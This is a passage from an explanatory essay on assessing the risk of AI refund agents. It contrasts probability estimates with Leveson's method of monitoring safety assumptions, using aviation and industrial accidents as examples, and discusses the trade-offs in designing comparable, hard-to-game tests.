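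A car's star rating doesn't measure how likely a particular driver is to die on the road, which also depends on speed, alcohol, the roads and the distance driven. The rating is still useful because a given crash does much the same to a human body in any country. The consequences of an AI agent's mistake depend much more on the setting. A car's rating also normally stays valid for six or seven years, while a refund agent might change several times a year.

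### Probabilities or broken assumptions?

The profile depends on probabilities, and safety researchers disagree about how much to trust them. Risk analysts want *calibrated* estimates, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a degree of confidence. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, a lack of data is a reason to use probability, because probability lets people state how unsure they are, and two rational people with the same evidence should assign the same probability.

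Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, doubts that this works for complex systems. She reports that different teams assessing the same system have produced very different figures, and that analysts tend to leave out causes they can't quantify, such as poor management decisions and some software errors. She cites the lithium-ion battery on the Boeing 787, which was estimated to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of at least two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The disagreement between teams is stronger evidence than this single example, which doesn't show that most estimates are bad.

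Leveson wants engineers to write down the assumptions that a system's safety depends on, then watch for signs that one has stopped holding. They ask whether each assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than estimating how likely it is to fail. If it could, they should protect against that failure and consider monitoring the assumption. Each warning sign should have an action attached, because a warning alone may achieve nothing. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, an audit of the chemical plant found most of the practices that led directly to the disaster, but nobody corrected them.

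Her main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that aircraft would carry working transponders, that no two would approach each other faster than 1,200 knots, and that traffic would stay below a certain density. They also assumed that pilots would obey TCAS even when an air traffic controller gave them a conflicting instruction.

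In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Two controllers should have been on duty, but for some time the control centre had left only one working at night. One of the airlines was supposed to train its pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, in a conflict, but had long failed to do so. Someone could have checked the staffing and the training well before the accident without estimating the probability of a collision.

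One difficulty with Leveson's method is that almost any assumption could fail. She accepts that nobody can monitor everything, and notes that before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, it was collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which helped predict the loss. She also says that engineers can ignore the chance of a meteorite hitting an aircraft because it is too implausible, which is a judgement about likelihood even without a number. Leveson recognises this objection and replies that choosing between possible and impossible leaves less room for error than estimating an exact probability.

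Probability estimates work well for events that are common enough to count and for systems that resemble past ones, and Leveson accepts that they cause little controversy when there is enough relevant history. The retailer can estimate its small wrong payments this way. It can't do the same for a trick that nobody has invented or for the clerk's attention a year from now. For those, it needs warning signs (again with invented figures):

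| Assumption | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves about 5% of wrong refunds | She approves more than three of 20 slipped into her queue in a month | A second person checks refunds above $500 |
| One request in 100 is above $500 | The share passes one in 50 | Recalculate the losses |
| No one knows a trick that works | Several refund requests use nearly identical wording | Stop the agent and investigate |
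| The model is the one the retailer tested | The supplier changes the version | Repeat the tests |

The retailer still needs some probability to choose the thresholds. If the clerk's true rate stays at 5%, she will set off the first warning by chance in about 1.6% of months. If her rate rises to 25%, the warning has a 77% chance of catching it in any given month. A threshold of one approval would catch the change almost every month, but would also cause a false alarm in about a quarter of normal months. The two methods therefore work best together, because the retailer can use the estimates to predict its losses if its assumptions hold and the warning signs to tell when to stop relying on those estimates.

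### When the requirements conflict

The hardest conflict is between making a test resemble the real setting and making its results comparable. Suppose a trade association tests two refund agents in the same imaginary shop, where nobody checks the payments. Agent X wrongly pays 1% of small requests ($20) and 2% of large ones ($2,000), while agent Y wrongly pays 0.5% of small requests and 6% of large ones.

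| Expected loss per request | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shop where one request in 1,000 is large | $0.24 | $0.22 |
| Shop where one request in 50 is large | $1.00 | $2.50 |

Y is slightly better for the first shop and much worse for the second, so any single ranking would mislead one of them. The association could instead publish separate error rates for small and large requests, and each shop could weight them by its own mix. The shops would still share a common test, but the results would account for some of the differences between them. The association can't test how carefully each shop's clerk will check the agent's work, so each shop has to do that itself. When a shop decides whether to release an agent, its own test should count for more than the common one, which is mainly useful for choosing which agents to try.

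Keeping a test's items secret makes it harder to game, but outsiders can fully check the test only if the testers publish the items. Euro NCAP addresses this conflict by publishing the rules and varying the details. Testers can also release old items once they have replaced them.

Low cost conflicts with nearly every other requirement. A tester needs about four times as many test items to halve the gap between an estimate and its upper bound, and trials with people add still more to the cost. The retailer could rerun the cheap automatic tests for every release and repeat the trial with the clerk only when a change might affect her work, such as a new screen or a more persuasive model. Its figure for the clerk would then sometimes be several months old, so it would have to put the date of the last trial in the profile.
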